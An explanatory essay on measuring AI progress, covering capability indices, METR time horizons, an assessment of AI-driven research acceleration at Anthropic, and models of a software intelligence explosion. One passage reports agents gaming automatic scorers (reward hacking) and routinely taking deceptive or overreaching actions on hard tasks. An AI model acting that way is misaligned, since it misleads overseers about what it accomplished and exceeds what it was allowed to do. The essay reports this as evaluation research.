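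### One scale from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index needs no human times. It starts from benchmark scores that already exist and assumes that each one depends on a single ability number for the model and a single difficulty number for the benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives the equation:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α reflects how similar in difficulty the benchmark's questions are. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2.0 and an α of 4, GPT-4 (estimated ability 1.60) should score about 17%, and GPT-5 (estimated ability 2.65) about 93%.

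The researchers fitted all of these numbers together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. The method can compare two models that never took the same test, because the scores of other models that took both tests show which was harder. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the researchers set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old common-sense test, to 0 and its α to 1. The published index uses the same method with larger numbers.

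On the original scale, the best models gained 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The researchers found that ability scores predict the logarithm of METR's time horizons fairly well, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). By their conversion, a gain of 0.55 units multiplies the time horizon by 7.6, so at that yearly pace the horizon doubles about every four months.

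A single index score can't represent everything a model does. Claude models scored better on a coding benchmark than their overall ability predicted, and worse on one that uses images. The difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are also probably too high, because hardly any model has done well on them yet. The index is good for ranking models and following a trend, but it isn't obvious what a given gain in points means for the work a model can do.

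In late 2025, Epoch AI tested whether the trend had changed pace by comparing a single straight line with two lines that meet at whichever date best fits the data. The best-fitting date was April 2024, with growth of about 8 points a year before it and about 15 after. This near doubling is too large to dismiss just because two joined lines have more flexibility and so always fit at least as well as one.

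The faster rise in the index agrees well with METR's data. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 8 points a year the horizon would double every seven and a half months, and at 15 points every four months. METR's figures are seven months for the long run and a little over four since 2023. The rule comes from METR's readings, so the match in months is not independent evidence. But the near doubling of the pace, from 8 to 15 points a year, is visible in the index without converting points to months.

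### Is the acceleration real?

Part of the change in METR's trend comes from the change in its tasks. In the January revision, measured time horizons fell for older models and rose for recent ones. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 went from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while GPT-5, released 29 months later, went from 138 minutes to 214. Between these two models, the horizon doubled about every 6.2 months on the old tasks and about every 4.9 months on the new ones. The models were the same, so METR's choice of tasks alone made progress look about a quarter faster. METR considers the new set better but says it probably measures a slightly different trend.

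The shortage of long tasks is a bigger problem for the latest measurements. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the length of the others. When a model can do nearly every task in the set, the results give little evidence of where its limit lies. For this reason, Cotra (2026) does not take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, although she works at METR.

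In March, METR (2026) analyzed how much that reading depends on its methods. In one test, it changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this is better than the model's real performance, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. The model's occasional failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it crosses 80% sooner and 50% later than it would without them.

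This may explain why the 50% and 80% horizons had begun to diverge after years of moving together, which puzzled readers of *METR Time Horizons*. One reader took the divergence as a sign that noise had inflated the latest 50% figures.

METR also recalculated its time-horizon estimates without the roughly 15% of its tasks that are public. Most models' estimates changed by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on a handful of public machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. METR suspects the drop simply reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

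Differences of this size determine whether the last few measurements show acceleration. If the horizon rose from 3 hours for GPT-5 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 six months later, it doubled every three months. If the correct figure for Opus 4.6 is 7 hours, it doubled about every five months, which is slower than the trend since 2023. The overall rise since 2023 is much more certain, because the horizon grew several hundredfold and no reasonable correction to one model's figure comes close to that.

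The human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Many of the longest tasks probably seem that long only because someone overestimated them, which would inflate the best models' horizons. METR's rough correction lowers those horizons by about 30%, with a range of 0% to 60%.

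ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong contributor, carried this uncertainty through to the doubling times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that they changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons changed much more. Counting people's failed attempts as well as their successes raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

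The doubling time is more reliable because an error that affects all tasks equally doesn't change it. If every task takes half as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon is half as long, but the doubling time is the same. ErnestScribbler identified one error that would change the doubling time but could not test for it. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, those tasks look shorter than they should, and the recent models that can do them have improved faster than the chart shows.

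Treating every doubling as an equal step is also problematic. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models without assuming a particular relationship between how long a task takes a person and how difficult it is for AI. They found that difficulty rose fairly steadily with human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are 10-fold gains. Their statistical model predicted held-out results better than METR's.

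Models crossed most of that easy stretch between GPT-4, with a horizon of 4 minutes, and o1, with a horizon of 40 minutes. Some of the rapid growth in 2024 therefore reflected less progress than it seemed to. The gains since then are more impressive, because models had left the easy stretch by early 2025 and the horizon kept doubling. Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential growth.

Cheating could also exaggerate recent progress. An agent can sometimes satisfy the automatic scorer without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports this in some apparently successful runs on long tasks, and reports that agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions when a task was hard. METR uses software and human reviewers to look for such runs and rescores the ones it catches, but any it misses count as successes. Those would mostly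 be on long tasks, so they would raise the newest models' scores more than older models' scores. Cheating is unlikely to explain the whole trend, though, because Epoch's index draws on dozens of other tests and shows the same change of pace.

At about the same time, reasoning models replaced models that answer directly as the most capable models. Their scores on Epoch's index have risen more than twice as fast. This is a real improvement for anyone who uses the best model available, but it is less clear that the pace of progress has permanently increased. Developers may have found a method that raised scores quickly while it was new, and growth could slow again once they have used up the easy gains.

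Evidence from 2026 doesn't settle whether the pace has risen again. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz accepts that the public models could show a single jump at Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after it. He argues that unreleased models rule this out. METR's investigation at Anthropic, which included unreleased models, found that the company's internal index had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. For public models alone, there is strong evidence of a faster pace since 2024 but only weak evidence of a second acceleration in 2026.

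### Objections to the time horizon

METR's trend could be precise and still measure something unimportant. Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the chart is almost no help in predicting whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. He points to differences between METR's tasks and real ones that METR itself had listed. A computer can score every METR task, which excludes most work that calls for a value judgement. No task involves dealing with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few carry a penalty for mistakes. Witkin also objects that the human completion times come from a very small and unrepresentative group of METR's peers.

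METR concedes most of the first point. It says its tasks are "cleaner" than paid work, and the AI agents it tested did worse on the messier ones. In follow-up research, agents scored substantially lower when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. METR also warns that its contractors start each task with little background, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours of work for a new hire than for an experienced employee who knows the project well and might finish much sooner.

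The small sample affects the level of the horizons more than the trend. A group of unusually slow or fast people would shift every horizon by roughly the same factor, leaving the doubling time largely unchanged. But the sample matters a great deal to anyone reading "12 hours" as a day and a half of an employee's work.

When the Mythos reading came out, some commentators worried that the model had exceeded the chart's range. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, replied that it had done so only at a 50% success rate, which would be useless for many purposes. He argued that the same tasks still left plenty of room for improvement at 80%, and more at 95%. Naam puts the 80% horizon of Mythos Preview at 4 hours. Marcus adds that the chart covers only software, and that much of the recent gain probably came from the tools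 around the model, such as programs that run and check its code.

METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could ruin the result. It expects higher thresholds to show a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have risen at similar rates. That inference is reasonable for the years up to 2025. It is weaker for 2026, when the two rates began to diverge, and nobody has shown that a model's rare failures decline at the same rate as its common ones.

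In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had earlier praised the care that went into the tasks but rejected the idea of using human time to measure difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian's results suggest that this goes too far. Across METR's tasks, human time is a good guide to how hard a task is for AI, except in that flat stretch. The result applies only to software tasks of the kind METR chose. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels, and it expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

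Some very long time horizons seem genuine when the work is easy to check. METR and Epoch AI built MirrorCode, a benchmark in which an agent must recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the source code. By mid-2026, agents could complete some MirrorCode projects that would take a person weeks. The same agents were significantly weaker at strategic judgement.

### Shorter horizons inside AI companies

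In November 2026, the technology writer Ramez Naam compared benchmark results with records of how AI companies use their own models. At an 80% success rate, he calculated a time horizon of about 16 minutes for research work at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Benchmark estimates were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. His figure for OpenAI is higher than the company's own because he allowed for impossible or ambiguous requests and faulty tools.

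Some of the gap comes from differences in how time is measured. METR's times are for people new to the project, and by one estimate Naam cites, a specialist can be up to ten times faster, which could reduce a 33-fold gap to about 3-fold. The benchmark side of the comparison is another source of error, because Naam converted it from index scores. Multiplying his figures gives roughly nine hours for OpenAI's models and six for Google's, both longer than any 80% horizon METR had measured by May.

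Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implies. This claim rests on OpenAI's data alone, since Google has published data for only one period.

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents' success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

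The two accounts can both be right. We can fit METR's curve to OpenAI's figures by placing each group of tasks at its geometric midpoint, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

This calculation is crude because it uses only two groups of tasks, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data. But it shows how the disagreement can arise, since the 50% horizon doubles about every five months, close to the benchmark trend, while the 80% horizon hardly changes. OpenAI's agents got much better at long tasks they used to fail, but their reliability on short tasks did not improve as much. Company data therefore support Marcus's objection about reliability more than METR's chart does.

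The average also hides large differences between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, 35% when launching them, and 25% when writing code for running models. A company could hand over the monitoring to agents and still need people for most of the other work.

### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., October 2025) avoids some of these problems. AI agents attempt real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and people judge whether the result is at least as good as the freelancer's. An agent gets no credit for work that passes an automatic test but that a client would reject.

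The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects when the index came out. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which had shared the lead on Epoch's index a month earlier, both scored about 21%.

A doubling time would be misleading here, because the score can't exceed 100% and a rise from 2.5% to 5% may need much less improvement than one from 40% to 80%. Still, a 16-fold increase in 13 months on work that people had paid for is hard to reconcile with the view that progress is confined to artificial tests. Freelance projects are more clearly defined than most jobs, since they start with a brief and end with a finished product, and Fable 5.2 still fell short of the professional on nearly 60% of them.

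## Is AI speeding up its own development?

AI companies use their models to write code, run experiments and suggest ideas for the next models, so some of the faster progress since late 2025 may come from AI itself. The most direct evidence comes from one company, Anthropic, and most of it is secret.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, to find out how much AI was accelerating research there. Their report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is based on about 15 interviews and on internal data about benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

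The main public evidence is a chart of scores on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR was able to include three models that Anthropic had finished between July and October but not released. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on this and on evidence it could not publish, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

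METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and it had Anthropic's training figures to check this against. Anthropic uses more compute every year, but steady growth would only have kept scores rising at the old rate.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would be 1.2 times the old pace without AI. Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours says that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. The acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, so the 80% estimate applies only to October 2026.

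Most of the help comes from AI working as an assistant. One Anthropic researcher told METR that "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". Claude does not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but its share of routine research is growing. According to Anthropic's figures, Claude did almost none of the company's research work from start to finish in early 2026, but about a quarter by August, under human supervision.

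### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Most of the reasoning behind the 80% guess is also missing.

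Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

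That is a reasonable worry, but it leaves outsiders relying on METR's judgement, which METR concedes is far from ideal. Its team disagreed about the evidence, much of which could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. The index covers tasks that are easy to score, so it may overstate the improvement in other work, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR also gives reasons its estimate could be too low, including signs that some growth rates had recently risen again.

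METR also disclosed problems with the process. Anthropic refused a small number of data requests and dropped a planned check on how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team discussed a job at Anthropic during the period and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

Anthropic's later statements support the rough size of the estimate. Its safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the earlier rate of progress, and its public risk report in August put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR calculated 1.97, just under 2, from the private numbers. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR said the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk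 Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic has since said in a share-offering document that it has crossed the threshold.

### Other readings of the same scores

Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers. METR suggests two reasons for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

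Toby Ord also arrives at 1.4, but by a different method. Anthropic's Mythos models came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. If the fit allows for that jump, the remaining slope is only about 1.4 times the old one. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), by a pseudonymous LessWrong contributor, also fits a jump and gets a slope 1.63 times the old one. The difference between the two estimates shows how much the slope depends on a few data points, but both fits still leave some acceleration after the jump. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the scores were not the main reason for METR's conclusion, only the part it was allowed to publish. This may be true, but it can't persuade anyone who doubts METR's judgement.

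Another objection is that the acceleration is real but may have a different cause. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents with that change, because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Each company's rate of improvement therefore doubled once, at different times, and Anthropic's doubling could be the same gain from large-scale reasoning training, a year later.

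Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* supports the first half of this argument by linking the 2024 acceleration to reasoning models on three of four measures. The second half is harder to assess. In October 2026, METR still favoured AI assistance as the main cause after seeing Anthropic's data on reinforcement learning, the method behind reasoning models, but its reasons are redacted. Gains from catching up on a training method should fade as Anthropic uses up the easy improvements, whereas gains from AI assistance should grow with each better model. One year of scores is too little to tell the two explanations apart.

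There is good evidence that Anthropic is progressing faster, but the evidence that AI is the main cause is the opinion of experts who have seen better data than anyone outside the company.

### Why researchers' own estimates are weak evidence

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. That was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

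METR treats these polls as very weak evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that people answered with little thought. A faster employee also does not make a whole company faster by the same amount. If an engineer writes a program in an hour instead of a day and then waits a week for an experiment to finish, the project takes almost as long as before. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in May for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. After an earlier claim of a 4-fold gain, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what the survey question had been and how long people had spent answering it.

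People can even be wrong about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. In a 2025 trial, METR asked 16 experienced open-source developers to complete 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

The trial tested the tools of early 2025, so it is now mainly useful as a warning about self-reports. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes newer data in which AI appears to speed developers up, but by then the method had become unreliable. Many developers did not want to work without AI, so the participants and the tasks they offered no longer represented ordinary work. Tasks where AI helped most were the most likely to be missing, which would make the measured benefit too small.

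Code output can be measured without asking people for their opinions. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this means coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. In one simple model, if coding accounts for 40% of research output and everything else stays the same, 8 times as much code produces 8^0.4, or about 2.3, times as much research.

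Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion. The calculation holds only if each line of code is as useful as before, but AI may well write longer programs for the same job, and some code that works is not worth keeping. In another study listed in METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests on SWE-bench Verified.

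Whether an agent outperforms a person can also depend on how much each can spend. An agent might do better when each has $100 to spend on a problem but worse when each has $10,000, because the agent runs out of good ideas while the person keeps making progress. METR's Tom Cunningham has surveyed measures that compare agents with people at different levels of spending. Such a measure would be more informative than a count of code, since a developer cares how much progress its next million dollars will buy.

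### Why a doubling may need ten times the labour

A 12-fold gain in personal productivity does not obviously conflict with a 2-fold gain in progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from the 2-fold gain, without having seen METR's redacted evidence.

Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better methods. Suppose each used to contribute half of the progress. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve 3 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, because 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. If methods used to contribute two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the doubling and about AI's part in it.

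Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the rate requires 9 times as much labour. Cotra's range becomes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Months of faster progress also use up more of the easy ideas, which raises the rough estimate to 10.

Cotra notes that this estimate is surprisingly close to the staff's figure of 12. The match only weakly supports either number, because Cotra's estimate could easily be off by a factor of two and the poll by more. The calculation does show that AI's effect on researchers has to be much larger than its effect on the models they build. It also shows why the doubling might not last. If human labour keeps growing at its old rate, AI has to provide more and more help just to hold progress at the new pace.

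### Diminishing returns and the software intelligence explosion

Researchers can discover each idea only once, and they tend to find the easy ones first. AI developers have already removed duplicated text from their training data and corrected the balance between model size and the amount of data. The next improvement of the same size will probably take more work. AI progress will accelerate by itself only if better AI adds research effort faster than the remaining problems get harder.

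If AI progress kept accelerating itself while hardware and human research labour stayed fixed, the result would be a software intelligence explosion. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. But diminishing returns might prevent one, because even fully automated research could slow down if each discovery made the next one hard enough to find.

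Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at GovAI, models the contest between these two forces in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The level of AI technology, A, changes over time according to this law of motion:

rate of change of A = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

R is research output and δ is a constant. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, represents duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, doubling R makes progress only 1.4 times as fast. The exponent β represents how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1 and research output stays fixed, A rises by the same amount each year, so its percentage growth rate keeps falling.

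AI can raise R by becoming more capable or more efficient. In this model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it gets from a unit of compute on those tasks. Research needs both because its tasks depend on each other. If a company's AI can write code with a thousandth of the compute but only people can decide which experiments to run, the company still has to wait for them. If AI learns to do every task but becomes no more efficient, the company has to spread the same chips over more kinds of work, and its supply of AI labour stops growing.

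Efficiency and capability each have a return, which is the number of doublings that one doubling of accumulated research produces. For efficiency, these are doublings of the AI labour available from the same chips. For capability, they are doublings of the maximum research output that the remaining human-only tasks would allow if AI labour were unlimited. An explosion requires both returns to exceed 1.

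Tadepalli estimates the efficiency return by dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of research staff:

0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

Both numbers are logarithmic growth rates, equivalent to efficiency growing about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold. The efficiency figure combines four published estimates and relies most on the estimate of inference efficiency gains in *The Price of Progress*. That estimate alone would give a return of 1.36.

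The capability return takes more steps to estimate because nobody has a list of all AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons and assumes a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. He calculates from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. If people do half the work today, they would do 20% after one doubling and 8% after two. He counts only the 46% of horizon growth that came from better software, since an explosion has to happen without more hardware. The result is a return of 3.45.

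Both returns exceed 1, but efficiency only just does. In the long run of the model, each doubling of accumulated research multiplies the growth rate of technology by 2^(r − 1), where r is the smaller return:

| Smaller return | Growth rate after one doubling | Growth rate after ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.68 times as high | 0.02 times as high |
| 0.99 | 0.99 times | 0.93 times |
| 1.07 | 1.05 times | 1.6 times |
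| 2.52 | 2.9 times | about 38,000 times |

The 95% interval for efficiency runs from 0.45 to 2.52, with a central estimate of 1.07. At 1.07, about a thousand times as much accumulated research would make technology grow only 1.6 times as fast. This would still be an explosion under the model's definition, because growth keeps speeding up, but it would look like steady progress for a long time. At 2.52, the same increase in research would transform the world.

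Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times with inputs drawn from ranges that cover the published evidence. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of runs. In another 37%, only the efficiency return was too low. He warns against reading the 49% as a probability, because it depends on how he chose the ranges and on historical data that may not describe current research. More usefully, the rate of efficiency progress matters more than all the other inputs combined. None of the runs in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

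Earlier estimates of the return to software research differ just as much. One based on computer chess gives 0.83, one based on image recognition gives 1.2, and one based on language models gives 1.89.

METR's finding does not show whether the return is above or below 1. Anthropic was adding chips and people throughout. In the model, progress can also speed up temporarily while AI takes over more tasks, even if growth later slows, so a company can double its pace this way once without ever doing it again.

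### Is capability really the easy part?

The capability return looks safe at 3.45, but it depends on horizons measured at a 50% success rate. Tadepalli argues that the choice of success rate does not matter, because the 50% and 80% horizons grew equally fast in METR's original data. However, the two have since begun to diverge.

Replacing METR's trend in Tadepalli's formula with the slow rise in the 80% horizon for OpenAI's own research tasks in 2026 would lower the capability return to about 0.6, too low for an explosion. The OpenAI figures are too rough for this to be more than a warning, but it matters which success rate is right. A model that succeeds half the time may be good enough when a computer can check the work, but not when a failure wastes a week on thousands of chips.

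### Many AI researchers and too few chips

A company could run many thousands of copies of a model, but dividing research among them only helps if the work can be done in parallel. Ten copies can test ten training methods at once, though they can't start the second stage of a project before the first has produced a result. Copies of the same model may also be more likely than different people to have the same ideas.

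For this reason, Cotra says that a 10-fold gain in research labour is more like one researcher living through ten days for every calendar day than like ten people in place of one. Anthropic probably could not have gained as much no matter how many people it hired.

Tadepalli's model includes this problem through λ. His estimate of 1.07 for the efficiency return already reflects some duplication, since it comes from years in which companies were rapidly adding staff who worked in parallel. But those years can't show how much effort would be wasted if the number of researchers rose a thousandfold. Both returns are proportional to λ, so a drop of only 7% in λ would bring the efficiency return below 1. Halving λ would reduce the efficiency return to 0.54 and the capability return to 1.7.

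The shortage of compute for experiments is a bigger problem for the model, because Tadepalli leaves it out. The compute in his equations runs AI researchers but does not train the trial models they need to test their ideas, and he says that his conditions do not cover this bottleneck. Published estimates of how well research labour can replace experiment compute range from not at all to quite easily.

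Cotra's assumption that labour and experiments matter equally allows a rough test. If compute for experiments has grown 4-fold a year, about as fast as training budgets, then research inputs as a whole have grown at a logarithmic rate of about 1.12, compared with 0.86 for staff alone. The same progress therefore took more effort than Tadepalli assumes. With the chips fixed, AI could increase only the labour half of research, so the efficiency return would be 0.46 / 1.12, or about 0.4.

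Better methods might also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If that fell as quickly as the compute needed for AI labour, the return would be 0.92 / 1.12, or about 0.8, which is still below 1. The equal weights and the 4-fold growth are guesses, but the test suggests that a fixed supply of chips could prevent an explosion that Tadepalli's own version allows.

Real companies, however, can increase their supply of chips. METR saw no sign that experiment compute, training compute, data or a lack of new ideas would seriously slow Anthropic over the following 12 months, though its view of the bottlenecks changed several times and it is not confident in this conclusion. AI research can therefore keep accelerating for a while as companies add chips, even if software improvements alone could never sustain the acceleration.

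### The missing measurements

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies a different test to the same question. It adds up two effects of a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency on the rate of further discoveries. The direct effect is that past discoveries can make later ones easier or harder. The indirect effect is that better algorithms produce more capable models, which help with research. Progress accelerates by itself if the two effects together raise the rate of discovery by more than 1%. For instance, if the direct effect is 0.4%, the help from AI has to add more than 0.6%.

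Using existing data, the researchers calculate that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for the feedback loop between better AI and faster AI research to sustain itself. They roughly estimate that the actual gain has been 9% per point since coding agents arrived. At 15 points a year, the required gain compounds to about 8-fold a year and the estimated gain to 3.6-fold. By these estimates, the loop was too weak to sustain itself, although the researchers think it has been getting stronger. The 9% figure is based on engineers' own reports of their gains from AI, so it has the usual weaknesses of self-reported data.

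Their paper, which predates METR's assessment by seven weeks, also warns that faster progress may be narrow. AI could become very good at improving scores on research benchmarks without becoming equally good at other valuable work. METR's estimate has the same limitation, since it covers only well-specified tasks.

Cunningham and colleagues name three gaps in the public data: how fast algorithmic efficiency is improving inside the leading companies, how those companies divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Tadepalli's results suggest that the first gap is the most valuable to fill. A company could in principle publish its rate of improvement without describing the methods behind it, which would help rivals much less than publishing the methods too.

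Much of this information already exists. METR saw Anthropic's data on training compute, spending on AI agents and historical algorithmic efficiency, but Anthropic redacted the efficiency estimates. Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Anthropic has also released less detailed data than OpenAI on how its models perform in everyday research. McCandlish has promised a report with Anthropic's analysis of how fast it is progressing.

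## How far can a trend line be trusted?

A few companies hold much of the data that would explain AI progress, so outside forecasters usually extend a published trend. People have long forecast the cost of aircraft, chips and solar panels the same way, and researchers have checked how large the errors tend to be.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, noticed that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling at regular intervals, which he eventually put at two years. In its general form, Moore's law says that the cost of a technology falls by the same percentage every year:

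cost = A × e^(−rt)

A is the starting cost, t is time in years and r is the rate of decline. The equation has no term for effort or spending, so the predicted cost falls at the same rate whatever the industry does.

Wright's law is older. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright found that the cost of an aircraft depended on how many the industry had already built:

cost = B × x^(−w)

Here x is cumulative production, B is a constant and w is the strength of the effect. If w is 0.32, every doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 20%. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by doing. Under Wright's law, a government can make solar panels cheaper by buying a lot of them, while under Moore's law they get cheaper over time whether or not the government buys any.

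Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested both laws on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They used hindcasting, which means fitting a law to the data before some past date and comparing its forecasts with what happened next. They also tried four variants, including one based on annual production and one that combined time with cumulative production. The combined law fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it.

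Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. Computing technologies improved faster than the others but followed the same kind of curve.

In 1979, the economist Devendra Sahal explained why Wright's law and Moore's law might be hard to tell apart. If cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate g while cost falls exponentially at a rate r, Wright's law holds automatically, with exponent w = r/g. Nagy and colleagues found this pattern in nearly all their data. Combining the two laws therefore does little to protect a forecaster from large errors. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one law is badly wrong, the other is usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

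Data on AI could eventually show whether Wright's law or Moore's law predicts prices better. Token use recently grew about 25-fold in a year, while the price of a fixed benchmark score fell about 13-fold. Taken at face value, those figures give a Wright's law exponent, w, of 0.8, or a 42% price cut for every doubling of use. If growth in use slowed to 5-fold a year, prices would fall only 3.6-fold a year under Wright's law, but still 13-fold under Moore's law. The calculation is rough because the amount of work per token varies and developers learn from training models as well as from serving them.

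### How errors grow

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, turned Moore's law into a forecast with an error band. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + drift + shock

In a random walk with drift, the drift is the average yearly change and the shock is each year's random departure from it. Suppose a chip shortage leaves prices 20% above the trend. A forecaster who fits a line through all the points expects prices to fall back to that line. In a random walk the shock is permanent, so the forecast starts from today's price and stays 20% higher at every later date than it would have been without the shortage.

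In the simplest case, the variance of the forecast error is:

σ² × (τ + τ²/m)

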